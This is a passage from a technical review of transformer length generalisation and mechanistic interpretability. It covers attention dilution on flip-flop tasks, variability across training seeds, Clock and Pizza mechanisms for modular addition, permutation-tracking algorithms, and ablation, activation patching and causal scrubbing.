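If the latest write scores 5 points more than every other token, its attention weight is $e^5/(e^5+n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. This weight is 0.60 for 100 tokens and 0.23 for 512. The rest of the attention goes to tokens with irrelevant bits, which together can outweigh the right one. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the scores stay within fixed bounds, softmax attention approaches an even spread as the input grows.

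Length alone cannot explain why sparse strings were harder, because all the strings had 512 symbols. Dilution could explain the difference only in combination with another factor, such as a bias toward recent tokens, which would make errors more likely when many ignores come between the write and the read.

The other proposed cause is that a head concentrates its attention on the wrong position. To find the latest write, the head has to combine a token's content with its position. *TRA* (Opper, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) argues that the two conflict because standard attention treats them independently. Many designs add a content score to a position score.

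Suppose that being a write adds 10 points to a token's score and that each position closer to the end adds 0.05. An ignore more than 200 positions after the latest write then scores higher than the write. Reducing the preference for recent tokens would fix this error on sparse strings, but the preference is already too weak for dense ones. Two writes in neighbouring instructions are two positions apart, so their scores differ by only 0.1 points and the newer one gets just 10% more attention than the older one.

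Liu and colleagues prove for a simplified one-layer model that the problem remains even if a head puts all its attention on the token with the highest score, because the wrong token can score highest unless the weights satisfy an exact condition. In a small model trained to focus its attention, they also saw a head fix on an early write instead of the latest one. They describe this analysis as preliminary, and it does not show what share of the errors in the larger models comes from either cause.

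### Adding numbers longer than any in training

The RASP-L experiments had extended addition from about 40 digits to 50 with labelled digits and the units written first. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, kept both changes and went much further. They marked each column with matching letters, so that 42 + 39, in the usual order of digits, becomes a4b2 + a3b9. They also used FIRE, a more flexible way of representing the distance between tokens, and drew position numbers at random from a large range so that high numbers would not be new at test time.

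In one study, researchers trained transformers with 25 million parameters on 30 million sums of up to 40 digits. The best of ten runs got more than 98% of 100-digit sums exactly right, which they believed was the best result so far for transformers doing addition as text.

The ten runs saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. All of them had almost no training loss and were perfect on sums of up to 40 digits, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely. Zhou and colleagues then trained 15 models, one for each combination of three sets of initial weights and five data orders. Changing only the data order could also greatly change accuracy on longer sums, although some initial weights did well with every order. This accuracy also fluctuated during training, so a run's result depends partly on when training stops.

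Exact-match accuracy can fall with length even if a mechanism works equally well on every digit, because a longer answer has more digits to get wrong. A model with a 1% chance of error per digit gets 67% of 40-digit sums and 37% of 100-digit sums right. But this effect is too small to explain these results. A run that makes no errors on 1,000 sums of 40 digits probably has an error rate below 0.3% per sum, or 0.0075% per digit. At that rate, it would get more than 99% of 100-digit sums right. Runs that scored well below this must have made more errors per digit on longer sums.

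Apart from two runs that got almost everything wrong, more than 90% of the wrong answers had just one wrong digit, and the errors were spread fairly evenly over the columns. They were about as common with a carry as without one, so carries do not seem to be the main problem when the model writes the units digit first. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the errors may be attention glitches like those in the flip-flop task, but they did not test this.

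The longest sums in training mattered a great deal:

| Longest sums in training | Longest sums the models handled |
|---|---|
| 10 digits | 10 digits |
| 20 digits | 25 digits |
| 30 digits | 45 digits |
| 40 digits | 100 digits |

A failure to generalise after training on ten-digit sums is therefore weak evidence about what the same architecture would do after training on 40-digit sums. Larger models did not solve the problem. A model with 5 million parameters reached 80% on 100-digit sums, while one with 268 million scored lower. Stronger weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, made success only slightly more likely.

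### Why a mean or a best run misleads

The best of ten runs shows that this kind of training can produce a model that generalises, but it is little evidence of how often that happens. Even if only one run in five generalises, ten runs will include at least one success 89% of the time.

Ten runs are also too few to show how the outcomes are distributed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained models of many sizes, using 200 seeds per size, to add numbers of up to 35 digits in a similar format. They then tested the models on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some runs generalising well and others poorly.

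When results cluster like this, the mean may not describe any of the runs. If half score 95% and half score 5%, the mean is 50%. An increase to 60% could mean that every run improved a little or that some runs moved from the lower cluster to the upper one. Zhao and colleagues found a clear case in a second task, counting upwards from a given number. For some ranges of model size, wider networks had lower mean accuracy because fewer runs succeeded, but the average among successful runs did not fall.

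The most common result can also mislead, because it switches from failure to success when the share of successful runs rises by only ten percentage points, from 45% to 55%. Someone who trains one model at each size may see a sudden jump and conclude that the larger size made the task possible. In the addition experiments, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually with size.

Models with one layer were perfect on familiar lengths but never generalised to new ones, however wide they were. The one abrupt change came at three layers, where successful runs first appeared. Generalising therefore seems to require a minimum size, which is well below the size at which most runs succeed.

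All-or-nothing scoring could create clusters artificially, since an answer with one wrong digit scores the same as an answer with forty. To check, Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the answer, averaged over the test sums. The results still formed two clusters.

It is therefore more informative to report the share of runs that succeed and how well those runs do. Estimating that share precisely takes many runs. With 200 seeds, the 95% margin of error is at most about 7 percentage points. If four out of four runs succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 53% at 95% confidence.

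### Newer designs on similar tests

Several groups have since changed the architecture to remove these errors. Opper and colleagues designed threshold relative attention (TRA) to address the conflict between content and position. The head first scores tokens by content alone and discards those scoring zero or less. It then counts distance only among the remaining tokens. If only writes remain, the latest write is always the nearest token, however many ignores follow it.

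They trained small four-layer models with nine kinds of attention on the flip-flop task. For five of these kinds, the table shows the percentage of strings with no errors, averaged over four runs.

| Attention design | Ordinary strings | Dense strings | Sparse strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No position information | 100 | 0.15 | 99.97 |
| Learned score for each distance | 100 | 41.2 | 70.5 |
| Rotary encoding | 100 | 100 | 72.8 |
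| Forgetting transformer | 100 | 100 | 93.4 |
| TRA | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Ordinary strings do not distinguish between the designs at all. With only the sparse set, the model without position information would look almost flawless, and with only the dense set, rotary encoding would. (Rotary encoding represents distance by rotating vectors, and the forgetting transformer lets attention decay with distance at a rate that depends on the input.)

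But the scores in the last two columns are not directly comparable. Under Liu and colleagues' recipe, a dense string has about 115 reads and a sparse string only 3 or 4, so a model has many more chances to fail on a dense string. If errors are independent, getting 0.15% of dense strings right corresponds to getting about 94% of reads right, and getting 72.8% of sparse strings right corresponds to about 91%. The model that failed on nearly every dense string may therefore have made fewer errors per read than the rotary model made on sparse strings.

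The second row's average of 41.2% on dense strings has a reported spread of 47 points, so some of the four runs must have done very well and others very badly. TRA's perfect scores also come from just four runs, which is much weaker evidence of reliability than the LSTM's 100 out of 100.

TRA also did well on two other tasks, one of which was copying strings with repeated symbols. Ordinary transformers had failed to generalise on this task in the RASP-L experiments. After training on inputs of up to 50 symbols, TRA correctly copied 98% of strings with 200 to 300 symbols, while none of the other designs copied more than 4%. This supports Opper and colleagues' diagnosis. But TRA both discards irrelevant tokens and changes how distance works, so its success does not show which of the two problems caused the errors in ordinary transformers.

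Vasylenko and colleagues deal with dilution more directly by replacing softmax with a function that gives low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. After training on inputs of 64 tokens, their model reached 95.3% accuracy on inputs of 65,000 tokens in a task that involves recalling stored items.

Tasks that require many steps in sequence involve more than looking up the right token. In *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave transformers networks of linked calculations to solve. Some variables have given values, and the others are sums, differences or products of earlier ones, modulo 23. The models were trained on networks of up to 32 variables and tested on networks of up to 128. An answer counted as correct only if every variable was right.

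Standard transformers that wrote out their intermediate steps were nearly perfect on up to 32 variables, but their accuracy fell quickly beyond about 40. Altabaa and colleagues replaced the written steps with a block of layers the model applies repeatedly, with more repetitions for deeper networks of calculations. During training, they gave the model the values it should have reached after each repetition.

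This version did better than written steps, but its accuracy still declined slowly as the networks got larger. Altabaa and colleagues attribute the decline to small errors that build up in the activations. To remove these errors before they build up, they made the model convert its activations into definite symbols after every repetition. They also corrupted some values during training so the model would learn to correct mistakes. With both additions, the model was nearly perfect at every size they tested.

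This result shows that a modified transformer can carry out a step-by-step method on inputs four times larger than those it trained on, but the evidence does not extend beyond 128 variables. Because the training specified the algorithm in detail, the result does not show that a transformer would find it from questions and answers alone.

### From a failure to its cause

A stress test shows that a model fails on a type of input, but different faults could produce the same wrong answers. *Attend or Perish* (2025) introduces AttentionSpan, a benchmark meant to help identify the cause. It has six tasks, including addition, string reversal and a flip-flop task with several stored bits. For each step of a solution, the benchmark lists the earlier tokens needed to get that step right, so researchers can check how much of the model's attention goes to those tokens.

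The paper's experiments used Llama-3.2-1B, a small open language model. After further training on sums of up to four digits, it got 97% of such sums right but fewer than 2% of sums with five to ten digits. In a task that requires replacing symbols according to a given table, accuracy fell from 100% to 0% on longer inputs. On the flip-flop task, accuracy stayed at 99.2% on strings of up to 100 instructions, although the training strings had only ten. The same architecture trained from scratch scored 50.2% on those longer strings, about the same as guessing.

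When reversing long strings, the further-trained model put only 2.4% of its attention on the necessary tokens when it made errors, compared with 4.6% when it was right. In the flip-flop task, the share was higher on errors (38%) than on correct answers (19%). So too little attention to the necessary tokens may explain some errors in string reversal, but it does not seem to explain those in the flip-flop task.

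This evidence is only suggestive. The flip-flop figure for errors is based on just the 0.8% of strings that the model got wrong. The method also combines attention across layers and leaves out the MLPs, which could cancel or change what the heads copy. As *Attend or Perish* acknowledges, attention to irrelevant tokens does not necessarily cause errors. The bracket models with evenly spread attention were an example of this.

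Zhou (2026), in *The UNDO Flip-Flop*, added an undo instruction that cancels the latest write and restores the bit stored before it. The models were small versions of Mamba-2, which is a recurrent network and not a transformer. A two-layer model got 98.55% of sequences right on the training distribution. Zhou then tested it on a stress set of sequences with 11 writes, then 10 undos, some ignores and a read. Accuracy fell to 41.10%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The stress sequences were no longer than those in training, so length could not have caused the drop.

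Zhou proposes that the model flips the current bit at every undo. This usually works in training, where most undos are isolated, and it gives the right answer whenever the last two writes stored different bits. On the stress set, ten flips cancel out and leave the bit from the eleventh write, but the right answer is the bit from the first. If the bits are random, these two match half the time, so a model that only flipped bits should score about 50%. Zhou also altered cancelled bits in the sequences the model had answered correctly, and the results pointed to flipping in only 38% of them. The stress test is good evidence that the model does not track past writes properly, but flipping alone does not explain the 41% score.

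## Comparing the mechanisms that separate training runs learn

The ten addition runs in the previous section scored the same on familiar sums but very differently on longer ones. These scores alone do not show whether the runs learned different procedures or the same procedure with different amounts of error. To find out, researchers have to compare the internals of models trained separately on the same task. They have done this most thoroughly for modular addition, which has so few inputs that they can test every one.

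### Modular addition and grokking

In modular addition, the model receives two whole numbers from 0 to $p-1$ and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by $p$. With $p=12$, this is like adding hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1. With $p=59$, a common choice, there are 59² = 3,481 possible input pairs. A model that gets them all right cannot fail on rare or longer inputs, because the task has no other inputs. The remaining questions about robustness are whether the model still works when its internals are damaged, and whether another training run would produce the same mechanism.

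Researchers usually train on some of the pairs and hold back the rest. Many networks then go through grokking, which Power, Burda and colleagues described in 2022. The network soon gets the training pairs right, but its accuracy on the held-out pairs stays at chance until it rises suddenly much later. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, saw this in three two-layer transformers with $p=53$, whose held-out accuracy stayed near chance until about the 800th pass through the training data.

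Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one-layer transformers had learned by the end of this process. According to McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, the weights, activations and attention contained waves of three to eight frequencies. For each frequency, the network arranged the numbers around a circle and added two numbers by adding their angles. Ablation experiments supported this account.

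The mechanism is called Fourier multiplication because adding angles amounts to multiplying complex numbers. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) gives a compact version, in which $k$ is the frequency:

$$e^{2\pi i k a/p}\cdot e^{2\pi i k b/p}=e^{2\pi i k(a+b)/p}.$$

A full turn leads back to the same point, so the remainder takes care of itself.

At each frequency $k$, the network gives a candidate answer $c$ a score of $\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p)$, which is 1 for the right answer. With $p=59$ and a single frequency, the best wrong answer scores 0.994, so a little noise could make the network choose it. If the network adds up the scores from frequencies 3, 15 and 17, the right answer gets 3 and no wrong answer gets more than 1.94, because a wrong answer that scores close to 1 at one frequency usually scores much lower at another.

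### The Clock and the Pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu et al., 2023) named this mechanism the Clock and described a second one, the Pizza. Both begin by placing the two numbers on a circle. For 10 + 3 with $p=12$, 10 sits at 300°, with coordinates (0.5, −0.87), and 3 at 90°, with coordinates (0, 1).

The Clock multiplies the coordinates:

$$x=x_ax_b-y_ay_b,\qquad y=x_ay_b+y_ax_b.$$

This gives (0.87, 0.5), the point at 30°, where the 1 is. To compute this, a network must multiply two inputs, which attention can do.

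The Pizza averages the two points instead. The average is (0.25, 0.07), a point inside the circle at 15°, half the angle of the answer. For any pair, the average lies on the line through the centre at half the answer's angle. The network can then approximately double the angle with absolute values, which an MLP can easily compute, because $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. In the example, the doubled point is (0.18, 0.09), at an angle of 27°, which is closer to the 1 at 30° than to any other number.

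The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock lacks. The pairs 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 each sit on opposite sides of the circle, so both average to the centre, although their answers are 8 and 10. More generally, the score of the right answer is multiplied by $|\cos(\pi k(a-b)/p)|$. This factor is 0.97 for 0 + 1 and 0.26 for 10 + 3, even though both sums equal 1 modulo 12. An odd $p$ has no exactly opposite pairs, and a network can handle nearly opposite pairs by using additional circles on which they lie closer together.

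Zhong and colleagues used these differences to build two measures. The first, gradient symmetricity, compares how an output score reacts to a small change in the vector for $a$ with how it reacts to one in the vector for $b$. In the Pizza, only the sum of the two vectors matters, so the reactions are the same. In the Clock, the effect of changing one input depends on the other, so they generally differ. The second measure, distance irrelevance, takes the right answer's score $L_{a,b}$ for every pair and compares its spread among pairs with the same difference $d$ to its spread among all pairs:

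$$q=\frac{\frac1p\sum_d \mathrm{std}(L_{a,a+d})}{\mathrm{std}(L_{a,b})}.$$

A low value means that the score depends mostly on how far apart the two numbers are, as in the Pizza.

The table compares an ordinary transformer with one whose attention was held constant. The last row gives the accuracy when Zhong and colleagues kept only three circles in the token vectors.

| | Constant attention (Pizza) | Ordinary attention (Clock) |
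|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

Only the last row bears on robustness. The same damage lowered the first model's score by about 9 percentage points and did not lower the second's.

When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the constant-attention model, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in the model's outputs, but the Clock formula still accounted for 75%. Someone who had tested only the Clock formula might have taken the 75% as reasonable support for it.

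They also trained many models with attention partway between constant and ordinary. As attention became more ordinary, the models changed from Pizza to Clock, and wider models changed at a point closer to ordinary attention. But the Pizza and Clock labels cover only a minority of the networks. Among the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy, 34% had token vectors that passed a test for circular structure, and with two to four layers the share was about 6% to 12%. McCracken and colleagues attribute the odd shapes to plots that combine two different frequencies. This probably does not explain why networks failed the test, because the test looks at one component at a time and should accept any pure wave.

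### Two algorithms or one

McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one abstract algorithm, modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem allows a whole number below 91 to be recovered from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be in both the list 3, 10, 17 and so on and the list 10, 23, 36 and so on, and 10 is the only number below 91 that is in both.

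On this account, neurons respond when the answer belongs to a certain set of evenly spaced numbers, with a different set for each frequency. The output layer adds up the responses, and the right answer is the number that all the sets share. A prime modulus has no smaller factors that would make the sets exact, so they are only approximate, and neurons respond more weakly to numbers near the edges of a set.

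To test this, McCracken and colleagues replaced neurons' responses with fitted waves. Accuracy stayed at 100% across a wide range of training settings, with either kind of attention or none. The number of frequencies grew logarithmically with the modulus, as their theory predicts. But the link to the theorem itself is loose. Networks trained with modulus 66 tended to learn frequencies that correspond to exact remainders, but 100,000 small networks trained with modulus 91 showed no such tendency.

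Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock does not occur in practice. They examined the inputs to the MLP neurons in Zhong and colleagues' published Clock model, one frequency at a time. These inputs lay almost entirely on a flat disc, as in the Pizza model. Adding the two points produces a disc. The inputs would have formed a circle if attention had already multiplied the points.

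Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most. On a standard measure of the distance between distributions, constant and ordinary attention differed by only 0.02 to 0.03. Networks that receive the two token vectors side by side instead of summed differed from both by about 0.2. On gradient symmetricity, however, constant and ordinary attention were 0.78 apart, which the researchers rate as a very strong difference on their own scale. They also found that ordinary attention does some multiplying, because a few neurons already respond to the sum $a+b$.

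The evidence therefore counts against a pure Clock, but it does not make the two kinds of network identical. They use the same general strategy of narrowing down the answer with several frequencies, and they differ in how much attention contributes to combining the inputs. At a finer level still, even two networks of the same design can use different frequencies. Whether they share a mechanism depends on which of these levels one describes. For predicting what happens when most of the circles are removed, the broad description is too coarse, although the comparison in the table rests on one model of each kind. (Whether one abstract algorithm also covers other kinds of group multiplication is in dispute.)

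### Two ways to compose permutations

Modular addition has no new inputs on which to test whether a difference in mechanism matters. Sequences of permutations provide new inputs because they can have any length. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to give the order of three or five objects after each of 100 rearrangements. For each number of objects, they generated a million sequences and trained on 90% of them. Most of the models started from Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model.

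The training runs produced two mechanisms. One, the associative algorithm, merges neighbouring permutations, as in the general shortcut for automata. After layer $l$, each position holds the combined effect of the last $2^l$ permutations, so seven layers are enough for a sequence of 100.

The parity-associative algorithm first works out whether the sequence of permutations is even or odd. A permutation is even or odd depending on the number of swaps it takes to produce it, and a sequence is odd if it contains an odd number of odd permutations. This is the same as the parity task for bit strings, so the model can solve it in a few layers by counting. The result rules out half of the possible orders, leaving three out of six for three objects and 60 out of 120 for five. The model then finds the correct order among those left by merging neighbouring permutations.

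Li and colleagues told these mechanisms apart by predicting what patching and probing would show for each. In the patching experiments, they changed the first permutation in a sequence and ran the model on the result. They then restored the original activations in one layer, from the first position up to some later one, and checked whether the original answer came back.

In an associative model, information about the first permutation moves towards the end of the sequence in steps that double in length. The stretch one has to restore also roughly doubles in length with each deeper layer. A parity-associative model shows the same pattern if the original and altered sequences have the same parity. If their parities differ, the early layers have already passed the altered parity to the final position. Restoring a long stretch before that position then produces an answer that is partly right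 but has the wrong parity.

Li and colleagues trained linear probes to read the final order and its parity from each layer. In both kinds of model, the order probe succeeded on longer sequences in deeper layers. The parity probe succeeded from early layers onward in parity-associative models, but only in the last layer or not at all in associative models.

Patching and probing always classified each model the same way, and attention patterns were consistent with those classifications. In one parity-associative model for three objects, a head favoured odd permutations at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, while no head in the associative model used for comparison did so at more than 4%. Li and colleagues caution that these patterns are necessary for each algorithm but not sufficient, so the models may do something more complicated that produces the same patterns. The patterns are better evidence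 against the alternatives they considered, such as applying the permutations one by one from layer to layer.

### When the difference shows

Both kinds of model were nearly perfect up to about the length of their training sequences, after which accuracy fell steeply. Li and colleagues recorded the lengths at which accuracy on the exact order and on its parity dropped below 98%. The two lengths were the same in associative models, but in parity-associative models accuracy on the exact order dropped first. Associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than parity-associative models did.

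Here the counting held up better than the rest of the mechanism, which may be surprising after the parity experiments on automata, where models that seemed to rely on counting broke down on unusual counts. Li and colleagues suspect that parity-associative models complete the answer with brittle, possibly memorised rules. The models for three objects grouped the six possible orders into three pairs, each with one even and one odd order, but the pairs differed between runs.

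A smaller experiment shows that a test on familiar lengths can hide the difference. Li and colleagues trained five GPT-2 models on sequences that grew from 10 to 25, 50 and finally 100 permutations. After the second stage, all five were perfect on sequences of 25, but only the two that were learning the associative algorithm could already handle 50. The other three were learning the parity-associative algorithm.

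Models that differed only in the order of their training data could learn different algorithms. Architecture and starting weights affected which algorithm a model was likely to learn, while model size made little difference. GPT-2 models learned the associative and parity-associative algorithms about equally often, whether or not they had been pretrained on text. Pythia models mostly learned the associative algorithm when they started from pretrained weights and the parity-associative one when they started from random weights.

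Li and colleagues could also steer the outcome with a preliminary task:

| Preliminary task | Effect on the algorithm learned |
|---|---|
| Predict the parity of the sequence | Parity-associative, even in pretrained Pythia models |
| Predict the next symbol in documents with recurring topics | Associative |
| Predict the next symbol in random documents | No change |

The topic documents contained the same six symbols as the permutation task but nothing about how permutations combine. Because the random documents served as a control, extra training alone is unlikely to explain the change. It remains unclear why topics would favour the associative algorithm.

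For these comparisons, Li and colleagues classified the models by their errors after 10,000 training steps rather than repeating the patching and probing on each one. Errors usually distinguish the two types early, because parity-associative models learn the parity of the whole sequence before the exact order, while associative models learn both together. Still, the proportions are estimates based on outputs, and a model that combines the two algorithms could be classified in either group.

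### Algorithmic cores

All of these comparisons started from a guess about the algorithm. Schiffman proposes comparing models without such a guess, by looking for each model's algorithmic core, a small subspace of its activations that is necessary and sufficient for the model to do the task.

The method first records the activations at one layer for many inputs, in a matrix $H$. A second matrix, $J$, records how much the outputs would change if each activation changed slightly. The decomposition

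$$HJ^\top=U\Sigma V^\top$$

then ranks directions by how strongly the activations vary along them and how much the outputs depend on them. The top few directions form the candidate core. If the model stays accurate when everything outside the core is deleted, the core is sufficient. If accuracy falls to near chance when only the core is deleted, it is necessary. Finally, Schiffman fits a linear rule to the activations inside the core to see what they compute.

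The first experiment used three one-layer transformers that predict the next symbol in a random sequence. The sequence used four symbols, and the probability of each depended only on the one before it. The models' weights had almost nothing in common, but each model had a three-dimensional core that passed both tests. The cores pointed in nearly perpendicular directions within the models' 64 dimensions, yet their contents matched after a change of coordinates, with correlations near 0.99. The fitted rules had nearly the same eigenvalues (the numbers that describe how a linear rule stretches and rotates) as the true table of probabilities.

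Any accurate model might show this agreement, however it works. Suppose a network only stored the current symbol, with a separate coordinate for each of the four. A rule fitted to predict the next stored symbol from the current one would have the same eigenvalues, because they come from the sequence, not the network. The four stored symbols would also need only three dimensions once their average is subtracted.

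Modular addition is a better test, because a small subspace usually doesn't allow a simple linear rule for adding 1. Before grokking, the linear rules Schiffman fitted were a poor match, and their eigenvalues were scattered inside the unit circle. At grokking, the eigenvalues moved onto the circle, so adding 1 had become a rotation. Schiffman found this in all three runs without assuming anything about waves or angles. The runs differed in which frequencies they used and how many.

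After the models had solved the task, Schiffman continued training them with weight decay to 20,000 passes, and the cores grew from about 15 to about 50 dimensions. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task hardly changed, but reducing accuracy to chance required deleting many more. The number of frequencies approached 26, the maximum for $p=53$, although a single frequency is enough in principle. When Schiffman switched weight decay off after grokking, the cores stayed small.

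A penalty on large weights makes a mechanism spread across several frequencies because the penalty grows with the square of the weights. Suppose the right answer's score must exceed the other scores by 1. A single frequency with a strength of 1 incurs a penalty of 1² = 1. Four frequencies with a strength of ¼ each produce the same margin with a total penalty of 4 × (¼)² = ¼. This assumes that the frequencies use separate weights, and Schiffman shows that the reduction is smaller if they overlap.

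The same theory predicts that grokking comes sooner with stronger weight decay and with a larger modulus, which lets the computation be spread over more frequencies. In experiments with 12 seeds per setting, the delay before grokking was almost inversely proportional to weight decay, and it shortened as the modulus grew, closely following the predicted curve.

A model's tolerance of internal damage can therefore depend on when training stopped, even if its accuracy and basic computation stay the same. Different stopping points may also explain why McCracken and colleagues found only a handful of frequencies in each network while Schiffman eventually found nearly all of them, though the two studies also differed in architecture and training settings.

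### What it means when runs agree

Separate runs may learn the same mechanism for at least three reasons. The task may leave no alternative, as with the three-dimensional cores. The mechanism may tolerate errors and noise, which could make it easier for training to find and keep. Or the runs may share an architecture, a dataset and an optimiser that favour one solution regardless of how well it works elsewhere. Changing the seed leaves those shared conditions the same, so agreement between seeds cannot distinguish the third reason from the first two.

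Three runs are also too few to show how common a mechanism is. This is a much bigger problem for Schiffman's comparisons than for those of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues.

The permutation experiments show that an algorithm can recur across training runs without being robust. Most Pythia models trained from random weights learn the parity-associative algorithm, so a researcher who trained only these models could reasonably report that training on this task produces it. But this algorithm tends to fail sooner than the associative algorithm on longer sequences. Training more seeds would make the researcher more confident without revealing this weakness. Starting from pretrained weights, or training first on documents with topics, would turn up the associative algorithm for comparison.

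## Changing a model's internals to test a proposed mechanism

Researchers can test a proposed mechanism by changing activations while the model runs and checking whether its output changes as the mechanism implies. If one attention head in an adding model detects carries, disabling it should cause errors in sums with carries but not in others. Ablation, the simplest of these tests, shows only that some part of the network matters. Causal scrubbing, the strictest, tests a full hypothesis about what each part computes.

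### Ablation

Suppose a head outputs 5 when the units column produces a carry and 3 when it does not, and both cases are equally common. Zero ablation replaces the output with 0, and mean ablation replaces it with 4. The head never produces either value in normal use, so later layers may react in ways unrelated to carries. Resampling ablation instead uses the head's output from another, randomly chosen sum. That output is always 5 or 3, but it no longer depends on the sum the model is adding.

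*Causal Scrubbing* (Redwood Research, 2022) argues for resampling, which tests whether a part of the model supplies information about the input. If a head output 5 on every sum, resampling would replace 5 with 5 and change nothing, although the model might fail without that constant. Zero ablation would reveal the dependence because it replaces the 5 with 0.

The results also depend on which inputs the researcher averages over. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, trained six two-layer models to add three-digit numbers and output all the digits at once. All six were perfect. Kruthoff then zero-ablated the final MLP and scored each type of sum separately:

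| Type of sum | Digit scored | Right | Wrong by exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carries | Hundreds | 90% | 10% |
| Carry from the tens only | Hundreds | 14% | 86% |
| Carry from the units only | Tens | 10% | 90% |
| Carry from the units through a nine in the tens | Hundreds | 12% | 88% |

The damaged models still added the digits but usually left out the carried one. This error pattern is much more informative than a single accuracy figure, which would mostly reflect how many test sums had carries. Models with one second-layer head removed still added every carry that was due, but on sums without carries their hundreds digit was one too high 48% of the time and correct otherwise. Kruthoff concludes that this head helps decide whether a carry is due and that the MLP adds it, though the effect of removing the head varied a lot between runs.

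### Activation patching

Patching can test a more specific claim because the researcher chooses how the two inputs differ. The sums 28 + 45 = 73 and 23 + 45 = 68 have the same tens digits, but only the first needs a carry. Let $d$ be the logit for a 7 in the tens place minus the logit for a 6. In an invented model, $d$ is 6 on the first sum (the clean run) and −4 on the second (the corrupted run). Copying one head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run raises $d$ to 3.5, so by the formula for the normalised logit difference the head restores

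$$\frac{3.5-(-4)}{6-(-4)}=0.75$$

of the effect. Copying another head's output raises $d$ only to −0.5, which scores 0.35. Accuracy would give the first head all the credit and the second none, because only the first patch changes the answer from 6 to 7.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference more than other measures but warn that it can give a false positive. A patch that breaks the model and makes all its logits equal would bring $d$ to 0, which scores 0.4 in this example even though the model no longer favours any digit. Looking at the two logits separately would show this.

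The direction of a patch also affects the result. In 55 + 46 = 101, the carry into the hundreds requires both that the tens digits sum to nine and that the units produce a carry. Neither is true of 21 + 32. Suppose one head detects the nine, another detects the units carry, and an MLP combines them. Copying either head's output from the first sum into the second has no effect, because the other condition is still missing. Copying either head's output from the second sum into the first removes the carry.

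If two heads each detect the same carry and either is enough, the results are reversed. Corrupting one head has no effect because the other still works, while restoring one head in a corrupted run restores the carry. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore distinguish patches that show what is sufficient to restore a behaviour from those that show what is necessary to maintain it. The experiments that told the two permutation algorithms apart used restoring patches.

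### Interchange interventions

Patching an activation can restore the right answer without showing what the activation represents. An interchange intervention tests what it represents by setting one variable of a proposed algorithm to the value it takes on another input and predicting the resulting output.

Suppose a researcher believes that a certain activation stores the carry from the units digits. While the model adds 23 + 41, which has no such carry, the researcher replaces that activation with its value from 28 + 45, which has one. If the activation stores only the carry, the units digit should stay at 3 + 1 = 4 and the tens digit should become 2 + 4 + 1 = 7, so the model should answer 74, which is the right answer to neither sum. An answer of 73 would suggest that the patch also transferred other information about the second sum.

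The test can miss a structure that exists if the researcher matches variables to the wrong activations, a limitation stated in Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*. A variable also need not sit in a single neuron. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) examined recurrent networks and transformers trained on tasks that depend on a number the input does not state directly. The researchers could describe the networks with simple symbolic algorithms when they looked for the variables in subspaces of the activations. Searching over subspaces makes a variable easier to find, but it also creates a risk of finding a direction that produces the predicted output for the wrong reason.

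Geiger (2025) treats such interventions as tests of causal abstraction, which check whether a simpler algorithm describes a network's cause-and-effect structure. Ordinary patching, circuit analysis and causal scrubbing fit the same framework.

### Causal scrubbing of a bracket classifier

Causal scrubbing tests a whole hypothesis in each run, whereas an interchange test may examine only one variable at a time. The researcher first draws a diagram of which parts of the network compute which features of the input. Working backwards from the output, the procedure then replaces each part's activation with its activation on another input. If the hypothesis gives the part a role, the other input must have the same value of the relevant feature. If the hypothesis treats the part as irrelevant, the other input is chosen at random. The model should perform as well as before if the hypothesis is right.

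Redwood's researchers applied this to a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. A balanced string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and its nesting depth never falls below zero. Their first hypothesis was that two "count heads" check for equal numbers and one "depth head" checks the depth.

The string "())(()" has three brackets of each kind but closes one too early. The procedure replaces the count heads' outputs on this string with their outputs on other strings that have equal numbers of each bracket, such as "(())". It replaces the depth head's output with its output on a string that also fails the depth test, such as "))(((". Everything else that feeds directly into the final classification comes from a random string. The final classification should still be "unbalanced", because the substituted outputs still come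 from strings that pass the count test and fail the depth test, respectively.

The researchers measured the result as the share of loss recovered:

$$\frac{L_{\text{shuffled}}-L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}}-L_{\text{model}}}.$$

The intact model had a loss of 0.0003. Shuffling its answers among the strings, which corresponds to a hypothesis that explains nothing, raised the loss to 4.30.

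| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Count heads check for equal numbers; depth head checks depth | 88% |
| Same, but count heads also check that the first bracket is open | 93% |
| Adds how the count heads get their information | 88% |
| Adds how the depth head gets its information | 84% |
| Adds both details | 72% |

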